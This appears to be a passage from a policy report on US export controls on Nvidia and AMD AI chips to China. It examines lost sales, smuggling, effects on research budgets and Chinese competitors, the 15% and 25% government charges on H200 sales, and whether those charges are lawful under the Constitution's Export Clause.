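Chinese companies may not need a substitute for every Nvidia chip. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that many inference tasks "don't need high-end chips at all". Inference means running a finished model rather than training a new one. Beijing reportedly wants companies to use Chinese processors for inference first and save their H200s for training. Nvidia would probably have lost part of the inference business under any American policy.

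US controls hold back Nvidia's Chinese rivals as well as Nvidia. The SemiAnalysis forecast assumes that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will limit Huawei's output, and the United States restricts sales to China of both that memory and the machines for making advanced chips. Without any of these controls, Huawei would probably be making more and better chips, and Nvidia would face stronger competition. Nvidia prefers a comparison in which it can sell its best chips freely while its competitors remain short of parts, which gives the highest estimate of what the controls cost it.

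### Chips that reached Chinese users anyway

Nvidia's total revenue includes its original sale of chips that are later smuggled into China, but not the markup, which the smugglers keep. Its accounts may record those sales under Singapore or Malaysia.

The smuggling estimate that Feith cited, from the research group Epoch AI, ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power through 2025. At $25,000 per H100, that would be $7 billion to $40 billion in sales over several years. The price is a guess, and newer chips give more computing power for the money, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, smuggled chips seem to have met a good part of the Chinese demand that the controls were meant to block.

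The best-known suspected case is the Singapore company Megaspeed, which recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving restricted Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters report cited in China Money Network's *China Chip Restrictions Put Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang at Center of Washington* (2026). Bloomberg separately traced a Blackwell system to a data centre in Shanghai, and the system's manufacturer matched the serial numbers to a shipment sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Neither report established how the chips got to China or what part Megaspeed played, so it would be wrong to count the whole $13.3 billion as sales to China. Huang told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

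Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, which was usually legal. At a December 2026 hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). For Nvidia, a sale to a data centre in Johor that serves ByteDance is worth about as much as a sale to ByteDance in Beijing. The November 2026 rules on remote access may end much of this trade. If so, the controls could cost Nvidia more than before, unless other customers buy the chips.

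Chinese companies also stockpiled chips whenever they expected a new restriction, according to Gupta and colleagues. This raised Nvidia's sales before each rule and lowered them afterwards, so comparing the two periods overstates the loss each rule caused.

### Growth and the "zero" market share

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier. That quarterly increase of $58.8 billion is more than Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market for a year, which suggests that export controls have not crippled the company.

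Nvidia's reply is that a growing firm can still lose a market. Huang said in an autumn 2025 interview with the trading firm Citadel Securities that US policy had "caused America to lose one of the largest markets in the world", as TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* reported. The argument is sound, because a company that doubled its revenue might have tripled it under a different policy. But Nvidia would have needed the chips to do it, and in 2026 it was selling nearly everything it could make. The lost market should hurt more when supply catches up with demand, or if American customers cut back, because Nvidia would then have chips to spare and fewer places to sell them.

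In the same interview, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. He was evidently talking about advanced AI processors, since Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers that financial year was $19.7 billion. For those processors, "zero" was nearly accurate. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter when he spoke, or about 0.4% of quarterly sales in a market worth $50 billion a year.

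A year later the figure was out of date. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be nearly a fifth of a market that size, though the market has presumably grown and Nvidia has since stopped shipping. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to Reuters. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price exceeds $35 billion, more than Nvidia has ever earned from China in a year. Orders can fall through and large buyers get discounts, but customers who can't get the chip they want are evidently willing to buy a weaker one from Nvidia. Such sales reduce the cost of the controls to Nvidia, and they would be left out of a market share that counts only its most advanced products.

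The fall from 95% also began well before the H20 ban. In May 2025 Huang told reporters at the Computex trade show that Nvidia's share had dropped from 95% to about 50% in four years. Yet Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year to January 2025, because Chinese spending on AI was growing so fast. Its share could fall while its sales rose, so the drop from 95% to zero doesn't measure how much money the controls cost Nvidia.

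## Have lost sales weakened chip firms' research and market position?

Lost sales in China have not visibly cut research at the leading American chip firms. Nvidia, AMD and the three main equipment makers all spend more on research than they did when the October 2022 controls began. American suppliers across a wider range of industries did lose revenue and staff after Washington blacklisted their Chinese customers. Some good evidence supports the claim that controls strengthen Chinese rivals, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress the controls caused.

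Designing a chip can cost billions of dollars before the firm sells any. The industry argues that sales in China help to recover that cost and pay for the next design. Without them, it says, a firm does less research, its products improve more slowly and foreign competitors catch up. Chinese customers who can't buy American chips also buy Chinese ones instead, which helps Chinese firms pay for their own research. *Collateral Damage*, a memo from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a worst case in which lower revenue leads to less research, which lowers revenue again in a "death spiral".

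The argument that export controls weaken chip firms' research and market position can fail at several points. A firm might find the revenue elsewhere, or keep its research budget and pay shareholders less. China might also have built up its own suppliers even without the controls.

### The forecasts

The best-known estimates come from Varas and Varadarajan's *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020). The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, commissioned the study from their employer, Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They divided the chip market into 32 product lines and estimated how easily Chinese buyers could replace American suppliers in each. They assumed that buyers would replace 50% to 100% of their American chips in product lines where another supplier already held at least 10% of the world market, and none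 where American firms held more than 90%.

BCG made two forecasts, each covering three to five years. One was for a continuation of the 2019 restrictions, which applied mainly to Huawei and other companies on the Entity List, a BIS blacklist. The other was for a ban on all chip sales to Chinese customers. The table compares both forecasts with actual results for 2024 from *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank.

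| Measure (US chip firms) | 2018 | Forecast if 2019 restrictions continued | Forecast under a complete ban | Actual, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world market | 48% | 40% | 30% | 50.4% |
| Revenue | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $318 billion |
| Research spending | $40 billion | $30 billion to $35 billion | $16 billion to $28 billion | $56.2 billion |

The dollar figures make BCG's forecast look less accurate than it was, because BCG measured losses against a market the size of 2018's, about $475 billion, and the market had grown to $631 billion by 2024. Market share is a fairer test. A rise of two points doesn't mean much, since a swing in memory prices can shift shares that much, but a fall of eight points would be hard to miss. BCG expected most of the damage within two or three years, and by 2024 five years had passed, the last two under much tighter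 rules.

BCG assumed that all American sales to blacklisted companies would stop, but the Commerce Department licensed some of them, including Intel's reported sales to Huawei, which the department cut back only in 2024. BCG's forecast therefore remains untested.

The industry's argument is partly right, because research spending has grown in step with sales. Across the industry, it was about 17.7% of revenue in both 2018 and 2024. The forecast was wrong because sales rose.

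ITIF's own estimate is also a forecast, and a simpler one. ITIF assumes that American firms lose all of the $77 billion they earned from China in 2024, and multiplies that by 17.7% to get about $14 billion less research a year. It says clearly that full decoupling is hypothetical and that actual controls are much narrower. In its mildest scenario, where firms lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, research falls by little more than $1 billion. The report recommends keeping controls to a minimum, and ITIF names no funder for it.

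In ITIF's model, foreign firms take over every lost American sale in China, and American firms gain nothing in return. That is too pessimistic when suppliers are short of capacity. If Samsung sends more of its memory chips to China, some of its customers elsewhere may have to turn to Micron. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, similarly told analysts in July 2024 that the company models world demand for silicon wafers and doesn't mind which country they are made in.

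### What happened to suppliers of blacklisted firms

The strongest evidence that controls hurt American firms comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), which matched the dates when BIS added Chinese organisations to its restricted lists with a database of suppliers and their customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, published the paper as a staff report, and two of its four authors work in the Federal Reserve System.

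The paper's share-price analysis covers 156 American suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after BIS listed a customer, the supplier's shares fell on average 2.5% further than general market movements would predict. That cost the average supplier's shareholders $857 million. Multiplying by 156 gives the headline loss of about $130 billion.

The researchers then looked at the accounts of 655 firms that exported to China, 126 of which had a customer on the lists. They compared each affected supplier with others of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. Revenue at affected suppliers fell by 8.6% relative to the others, and employment by 6.6%. Operating profit as a share of assets fell by a quarter of its usual level. Spending on buildings and equipment didn't change significantly. The researchers didn't measure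 research spending, so the paper doesn't show whether the firms cut it.

Suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that these customers would be listed later or would resell goods to a blacklisted firm. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than comparable firms did and formed about 40% fewer new ones, based on the regression coefficients. The paper's text gives 60% to 68% for the second figure, apparently because of an error in converting the coefficients to percentages. Three years later, affected suppliers had still not made up for the lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

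This differs from Nvidia's experience in 2026, when it could sell nearly everything it made. The average supplier in the study had no backlog of buyers, so its experience is a better guide to what the controls would cost Nvidia in an ordinary market.

The study provides little evidence about the effects of the October 2022 controls, because its accounting data end that year and its sample covers many industries besides chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* wrongly presents the $130 billion as the market's response to the 7 October 2022 announcement. It also suggests that China's ban on Micron's products probably contributed to a 49% fall in the company's revenue in its 2023 financial year. The ban came about three months before that year ended, so it can explain only a small part of the fall.

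### Research budgets after 2022

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* comes closest to testing this for chip firms after October 2022. Andreas Schumacher, its author, read transcripts of investor calls from the 30 companies in a leading chip-industry share index to find out which ones the controls had affected. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of rules. The study lists no funder.

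After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected firms and other firms. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected firms and 12% at other firms. After the 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at affected firms and 27% at other firms. Schumacher found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

CSIS's study shows that any harm to research was too small to outweigh the AI boom, but not that controls encourage research. The 2022 rules targeted AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected firms were the ones best placed to profit from the boom, as CSIS acknowledges. The sample also slightly favors firms that did well, because it includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, and a firm badly damaged by the controls might have dropped out by then.

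The companies' annual reports show much the same pattern over a longer period. Their financial years end in different months, so the columns below don't cover exactly the same months for each company. Nvidia's figures are for the years ending in January 2023 and January 2025.

| Firm | Research spending around 2022 | Latest year compared | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $7.3 billion | $12.9 billion | 76% |
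| AMD | $5.0 billion | $8.1 billion (2025) | 62% |
| Applied Materials | $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion (2025) | 29% |
| Lam Research | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion (2025) | 31% |
| KLA | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion (2025) | 23% |

American consumer prices rose by roughly a tenth over the same years, so these are real increases. Intel, the main exception, cut research spending from $17.5 billion in 2022 to about $14 billion in 2025, but it was losing customers to AMD and losing a lot of money on its factories, and China was a small part of its trouble.

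A chip firm's research budget can grow and still be smaller than it would have been with more Chinese sales. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of the difference. Between the fiscal years ending in January 2023 and January 2025, its revenue rose by $103.5 billion and its research spending by $5.6 billion, or about 5 cents of research for each extra dollar of sales. At that rate, the $10.5 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia says it lost in 2025 would have paid for less than $0.6 billion of research. At ITIF's rate of 17.7% of sales, they would have paid for $1.9 billion.

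Even $0.6 billion may be too high, because Nvidia doesn't seem to be short of money for research. In the year of the H20 ban, its operating expenses excluding share-based pay, most of which are research, rose by 42% to $16.7 billion. It returned about $26.0 billion to shareholders in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia, and $28.1 billion in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The cash returned in those six months could have paid that year's operating expenses more than three times over. Nvidia's research is more likely to be limited by how many good engineers it can hire and how many projects it can run at once.

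That reasoning applies much less to a small supplier with thin profits and a few large Chinese customers. The equipment makers fall in between. They have stayed very profitable, but much of their recent growth came from China, and some of it may not last.

In the equipment industry, the controls may have harmed American factories more than research. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, compared the three main American toolmakers' sales to China with exports of chipmaking equipment from US soil. In 2016 sales were 1.1 times exports, so the firms shipped nearly everything from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. Some early rules applied only to goods shipped from the United States, and firms could legally avoid them by shipping from Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Lower costs in Asia presumably contributed too, but the ratio rose much faster after 2020,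 when the controls tightened.

### Have the controls built up Chinese rivals?

Nvidia could raise its research budget every year and still lose ground to Huawei. When a Chinese company switches to Huawei's chips, Huawei gains revenue and learns what problems the customer had. The customer's engineers also learn Huawei's software and rewrite their programs to run on it. After that, they have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the US lifts every restriction. If this argument is right, a lost sale costs Nvidia more than the price of the chip, and the extra cost won't show up in its accounts for years.

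Crosignani and colleagues found some support for this in their data on Chinese firms. After BIS listed them, Chinese firms formed roughly 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable firms did. Their total number of suppliers barely changed, which suggests that they replaced the American suppliers they had lost. Revenue also rose by about 14% to 17% at existing suppliers in allied countries. But the analysis of Chinese firms rests on very few blacklisted companies, which account for 211 of about 271,000 observations. The supplier counts also don't measure whether the new suppliers are as good as the old ones.

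Other evidence is mostly about when China began pushing for self-sufficiency in chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the controls prompted an all-out, government-backed drive. In May 2024 Beijing announced a new chip investment fund of $47.5 billion. But CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* dates the first such fund to September 2014, years before Washington restricted chip sales to any large Chinese company.

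Allen makes this reply at length in CSIS's paper on the equipment industry. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, paid for the paper. A 2006 Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in chips, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for individual machines, such as making 30% of the equipment for 14 to 20 nanometre chips at home by 2025. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) Allen also points to solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese firms became world leaders without American export controls to spur them on. Research spending at China's eight largest listed equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though the growth slowed somewhat after 2021.

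China's ambition clearly came first, but Allen accepts that it grew much stronger in April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Within about a year Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese chipmaker, had begun to remove American technology from its factories, a campaign that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to Yangtze Memory at the time, but it feared future ones, and a promise to resume sales would probably not have reassured it.

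Export controls on Nvidia's chips give Huawei customers, but controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Huawei's 2023 phone shows both effects. Huawei needed a new source of advanced processors after losing American ones, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made them at 7 nanometres, using imported machines that the controls had failed to stop. For AI chips, the shortage of machines and memory still seems to matter more than the gain in customers, judging by the high prices Chinese buyers were paying for H200 servers in October 2026.

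American toolmakers have more reason to worry, because China can already make some of the older types of equipment. Another CSIS paper, reposted by *The Republic of Agora*, describes how Chinese chipmakers "design out" American tools by choosing Chinese, Japanese or European ones when they plan a production line. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* suggests that within a few years the damage to American industry may hurt US security more than the controls help it.

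So far, sales figures don't show that chip firms' research or market position has weakened. Chinese equipment makers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, according to CSIS, or about 15%, according to the research firm Bernstein. The three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. But Chinese factories were stockpiling machines ahead of further restrictions, and in 2024 ASML's chief executive warned that the factories would need time to absorb what they had bought. Strong sales in those years could therefore hide the loss of future customers.

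Allen's figures stop in 2024 and leave out Huawei's own equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish their research spending. If the controls have produced a serious new competitor to the American toolmakers, it may well be one of these subsidiaries.

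## How did the United States come to charge for chip sales to China?

The US government first asked for a share of chip sales to China in August 2025, when it requested 15% of the revenue from two chips that Nvidia and AMD had weakened to meet earlier export limits. It never put the request into a regulation, and Nvidia's top lawyer has since testified that the company paid none of it. For the more powerful H200, the government settled on 25% and wrote the charge into law as an import tariff. The tariff can apply to these chips because the January 2026 export rules require them to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

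### The 15% request

On 10 August 2025, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported, citing one person familiar with the deal, that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD 15% of its revenue from MI308 sales there, in return for export licences. President Trump confirmed the deal the next day, telling reporters that he had first asked Jensen Huang for 20%. By the end of the month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting it as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

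Nvidia described the deal much more cautiously. Kress, its finance chief, told analysts in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned investors in its quarterly filing that any such request could lead to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that didn't have to pay. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reported Nvidia's position that it owed nothing until it saw "a true regulatory document".

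That document never came. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that the company had refused to pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (Gooding 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Teter also thought that export law and the Constitution forbade the charge. He testified that he had "pointed out" that Nvidia wouldn't pay, which could mean that he told officials or Nvidia's own executives.

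Teter said under oath that Nvidia hadn't shipped much under the August licences and "didn't pay any 15 percent". His answer fits what Nvidia told investors at the time. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under those licences, so the government's share would have been only about $9 million, and officials had little reason to fight over it.

It is unclear whether AMD paid the government the 15%. Lisa Su, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company had licences for some MI308s and was ready to pay, according to investingLive's *AMD ready to ship licensed AI chips to China* (2025). AMD sold about $390 million of the chips to China that quarter, so the government's share would have been almost $60 million. Techmeme's *AMD reports $390M in revenue from MI308 AI chip sales in China* noted that Su dated the orders to very early in 2025, which was before anyone had proposed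 a fee.

News reports from August 2025 that the two companies had "agreed to pay" 15% are a poor guide to what happened. Nvidia got its licences without paying, which suggests that officials didn't strictly require payment, or at least not in advance.

### How 15% became 25%

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the United States received 25%, and that "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. The announcement didn't specify what the 25% was a share of, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out. (The service is a nonpartisan research body that works for Congress.)

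Huang described the bargaining a year later, in a closed-door interview with senior members of the two House committees on 1 December 2026. He had been chief executive throughout the 2025 negotiations and had resigned in early November 2026, but CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026) lists him as chief executive, so he seems to have been back in the job by then.

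In *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Cameron (2026) reports that Huang told the lawmakers, "President Trump started at 50 percent." Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%, the rate the government had already requested for the H20. He was in effect asking it not to charge a higher rate for a much better chip. Trump then decided on 25%, and Huang accepted.

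Huang also told the committees that Nvidia would have found it very hard to make a profit at 50%, according to BigGo Finance. Nvidia's accounts make that doubtful. If the H200 earns the 71% gross margin that Nvidia made before the H20 write-down, a 50% share would leave $21 of each $100 in sales, after the cost of making the chips, to cover research, overheads and profit. A 25% share would leave $46. Nvidia might still reasonably have preferred to sell the chips elsewhere if it could find buyers.

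In Teter's account of the same talks, Trump was trying out numbers more than haggling. Teter said Trump asked what would happen if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and Huang explained how each would affect the business. According to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026), a commentary that draws on the transcript, the stated reason for charging was that more money should go to the Treasury.

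Teter's list of rates stops at 25%, while Huang remembered a demand for 50%. The two accounts could describe different conversations, and Huang is the better witness to what Trump asked of him. But he was only one side of the negotiation, and the lawmakers complained that he repeatedly couldn't recall important details. The White House had also emailed his lawyers beforehand to urge "thoughtful" answers. Nobody seems to have published a contemporary record of the 50% demand, whereas Trump announced the 25% rate publicly and then wrote it into a proclamation.

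Huang was offering 15% of H200 sales at the same time as his general counsel held that there was no lawful way to pay 15% of H20 sales. Huang's testimony may reconcile these positions. He said Nvidia would comply with a charge if the government enacted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry rather than to one company or one type of chip. A tariff looks much closer to that than a private understanding does.

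Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew a more critical conclusion from Teter's interview, saying that Teter had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal and that a workaround was then used for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). The government asked for money directly, Nvidia's lawyer objected, and the next charge was a tariff, which fits his account. But Meeks opposes the policy, and officials could have spotted the legal problem without Teter, since outside lawyers were raising it in the press within days of the August deal.

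### The route through the United States

The government imposed the charge through two measures that took effect on 15 January 2026. One was the BIS rule that opened the H200 to case-by-case review. The other was a presidential proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It was issued under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security. The BIS rule sets no fee and the proclamation doesn't mention China, so the charge on sales to China comes from the two combined.

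An H200 on its way to a Chinese customer goes through these steps:

1. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, which is much closer to the customer than to the United States.
2. The exporter applies to BIS for a licence. BIS reviews the application case by case only if the chip will leave from the United States. A direct shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) confirms.
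3. The chip travels to the United States, and the importer declares it to customs. A tariff of 25% of its value falls due.
4. An independent laboratory tests samples from the batch to check that the chip's speed, memory and connections match the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there.
5. The chip leaves for China under the licence. The importer can't reclaim the tariff.

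The last step, a ban on refunds, departs from normal practice. Companies that re-export imported goods can usually recover most of the duty through a refund known as drawback. Without the ban, Nvidia could have paid the 25% tariff when the chips arrived and reclaimed nearly all of it when they left. The ban also means the importer bears the tariff even if Chinese customs later rejects the chips, which was a real risk for much of 2026.

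The chips enter the United States because they must be tested there. A competent laboratory in Taipei could measure their speed just as accurately, though BIS may find a US laboratory easier to supervise. CNAS suggested in January 2026 that the requirement served both to check the chips independently and to collect an export fee as an import tariff. The White House had said in December 2025 that the chips would undergo a security review in the United States and that the government would take its 25% as they arrived from Taiwan.

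Customs applies the 25% tariff to the value of the imported goods, so it can differ from the share of revenue that Trump announced. Suppose Nvidia buys a finished H200 from its manufacturer for $15,000 and sells it to a Chinese company for $25,000. If customs accepts $15,000 as the import value, the tariff is $3,750, or 15% of the final price. If customs uses the price the Chinese buyer pays, the tariff is $6,250. The proclamation has no special rule for choosing between these prices, so ordinary customs law would decide, and the answer may depend on who imports the chip and how the parties arrange the sale.

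The proclamation's wording may also let exporters avoid the duty by using foreign trade zones, which are secured sites inside the United States where companies can store or process imports before paying duty. The 25% rate is fixed when a chip enters a zone, but the duty is due only when the chip leaves the zone for the American market. An exporter might therefore try to test chips inside a zone and send them on to China untaxed. BIS could refuse the licence, since case-by-case review gives it wide discretion. CNAS assumed in its forecasts that the administration would approve only chips on which it collected the 25%.

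### A tariff that exempts most American buyers

This tariff exempts nearly everyone who uses the chips in the United States, whereas tariffs normally raise the cost of foreign goods for domestic users. Importers owe nothing on chips for large American data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can also exempt any other use that strengthens the American technology supply chain. None of the listed exemptions covers sales to China.

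Some American buyers could still owe the tariff. The data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A large bank that imported H200s for a 20-megawatt data centre would seem to owe the tariff unless it used them for research or the Commerce Secretary granted an exemption. This group is probably small, because most American buyers had already moved to Blackwell chips.

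The proclamation's technical limits are just as narrow. It covers chips in two small ranges, defined by total processing performance (the measure of computing power that BIS uses) and by how quickly the chip can exchange data with its memory:

| Tariff range | Total processing performance | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Chip it catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
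| Second | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

According to CNAS, these are the only two chips that fall under both the tariff and the relaxed export policy. Nvidia's older H100 has almost the same processing score as the H200 but slower memory. BIS could license it for China under the new policy, but the tariff would not apply. The H20 and MI308 fall outside both ranges, so the proclamation did not turn the old 15% request into law.

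The proclamation's stated purpose does not easily explain such narrow ranges. The Commerce Department had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence on foreign suppliers threatens national security. Taxing chips that briefly pass through an American laboratory on their way to China does almost nothing to reduce that dependence. The department delivered its findings on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25% charge. The Congressional Research Service wrote that critics might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" rather than imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

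Defenders of the tariff have two replies, which the Congressional Research Service also sets out. The tariff might apply to some chips for American use, as in the example of the bank, and a company could avoid it on sales to China by making the chips in the United States. The 25% saving is large enough to give companies some incentive to do that. But a manufacturer can't easily move production of an ageing chip across the Pacific, and the tariff doesn't apply to the newer chips that American factories would have more reason to make. The proclamation mentions a possible second phase, with broader semiconductor tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American production, which would look much more like an ordinary industrial tariff.

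For now, the 25% works almost entirely as a charge on sending two chips to China. CNAS says it is in effect an export fee, while Huang described it to the House committees as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. The label matters because American law treats import tariffs, export taxes and licence fees very differently.

The government could use the same method for better chips. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% of Blackwell sales to China. BIS would first have to relax its export policy for Blackwell, and Trump would have to widen the tariff's technical ranges, whose upper limits are currently well below Blackwell's specifications.

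## Can the government lawfully charge for permission to export?

A charge set as a percentage of export sales is probably unlawful, though no court has ruled on the charges the US government asked chip firms to pay. The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 statute forbids fees in connection with export licence applications. The 25% charge on H200 chips does not openly conflict with either because customs collects it as an import tariff. Critics say this stretches the president's power under Section 232, which covers only measures to "adjust" imports.

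Congress could rewrite either statute, but changing the Export Clause would take a constitutional amendment. The clause is therefore the most serious obstacle to funding AI safety research through charges on chip exports.

The Congressional Research Service examined all three barriers in March 2026 and called each question debatable or uncertain. Its lawyers usually set out the arguments without choosing between them, so their neutrality doesn't mean both sides are equally likely to win.

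### The Export Clause

The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." When delegates wrote the Constitution in 1787, Southern states depended heavily on crop exports and feared that a Northern majority in Congress would tax those exports.

Courts apply the clause strictly. IBM used foreign insurers to cover some shipments to its subsidiaries abroad, and the IRS taxed the premiums. The tax applied to many kinds of foreign insurance and didn't single out exports. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court still held that the government couldn't collect it on insurance for goods in export transit. Earlier rulings had struck down taxes on shipping documents and ship charters for exports.

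Exporters still owe ordinary taxes. In 1904 the Court allowed a tax on cheese made under contract for export, because the tax applied before the cheese began its journey. In 1918 it allowed a general tax on the net income of a company that mainly exported. But in 1923 it rejected a tax on the export sale of baseball equipment, because the buyer took ownership when the seller handed the goods to the export carrier.

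The government may also charge exporters a user fee. The modern test comes from a dispute over the harbour maintenance tax, a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo passing through American ports. The United States Shoe Corporation paid it on exports in the spring of 1994 and sued for a refund. The government argued that the tax was a fee for using the ports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company. It held that a valid fee "must fairly match the exporters' use of port services and facilities". The tax was based on the value of the cargo, which doesn't affect how much dredging a ship needs. That depends on things like the ship's size and how long it stays in port.

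The Court contrasted the harbour tax with a charge for tobacco stamps that it had upheld in 1876. Tobacco for export was exempt from a federal tax, but exporters had to put a stamp on each package to prevent fraud. Each stamp cost 25 cents regardless of the package's size or value, and that price was reasonable given what the system cost to run.

A 25% charge on chips fails this test badly. At a rough price of $25,000 a chip, an exporter could owe up to $625,000 on a sale of 100 H200s and up to $625 million on a sale of 100,000, but BIS doesn't do a thousand times as much work on the larger licence application. The required chip tests don't help justify the charge either, because an independent laboratory does them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration doesn't appear to have claimed that the charge is a user fee.

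Earmarking the money for AI safety research wouldn't make the charge lawful. The harbour tax went into a fund for harbours, which exporters use, and courts still rejected it. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court struck down a per-barrel charge on exported crude oil that went into a fund for oil spills. Safety research is even less of a service to the exporter than what those funds paid for.

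### Does an import tariff avoid the clause?

The H200 charge differs from these taxes because it is due when the chips enter the United States and, at least formally, isn't limited to chips bound for China. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might therefore find that it isn't a tax on exports.

But the chips would have no reason to enter the United States if BIS didn't require testing there. A court could treat the whole detour as part of their journey to China, and the tariff as a tax on goods in the course of export. In the tobacco case the Court wrote that judges "must regard things rather than names". In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) compares the tariff to the old taxes on export insurance, which the Court struck down because exporters couldn't ship without insurance. Dong works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates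 for Safe Science & Technology, and wants someone to sue. Still, the critics seem to have the better argument, mainly because the tariff exempts nearly every American buyer.

The earlier 15% request raised a different problem, because H20s could go straight from Asia to China and so were arguably never "exported from any State". Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this argument in Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025). Dong accepts that some cases support it and that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the question. By routing H200s through the United States, the administration was able to rely on a tariff statute, but it gave up this argument because those chips do leave from an American state.

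Packard also noted that the clause restrains Congress, whereas the president made the deal. This does little to help the government, because a president acting without Congress has no power to tax, as Packard acknowledged. He added that the 1918 case permits taxes on income from exports. That does little to help either, because the 1918 tax covered companies' net income in general, while the 15% applied to revenue from particular chips in one country.

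The companies' reported agreement to pay doesn't matter much either. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argued that an agreement in exchange for licences can't make an unconstitutional tax lawful. Erik Jensen, an Export Clause scholar at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he couldn't see how to characterise the payment as anything but a tax.

### The ban on licence fees

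The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for an export licence. Congress put a similar ban in a 1979 export law.

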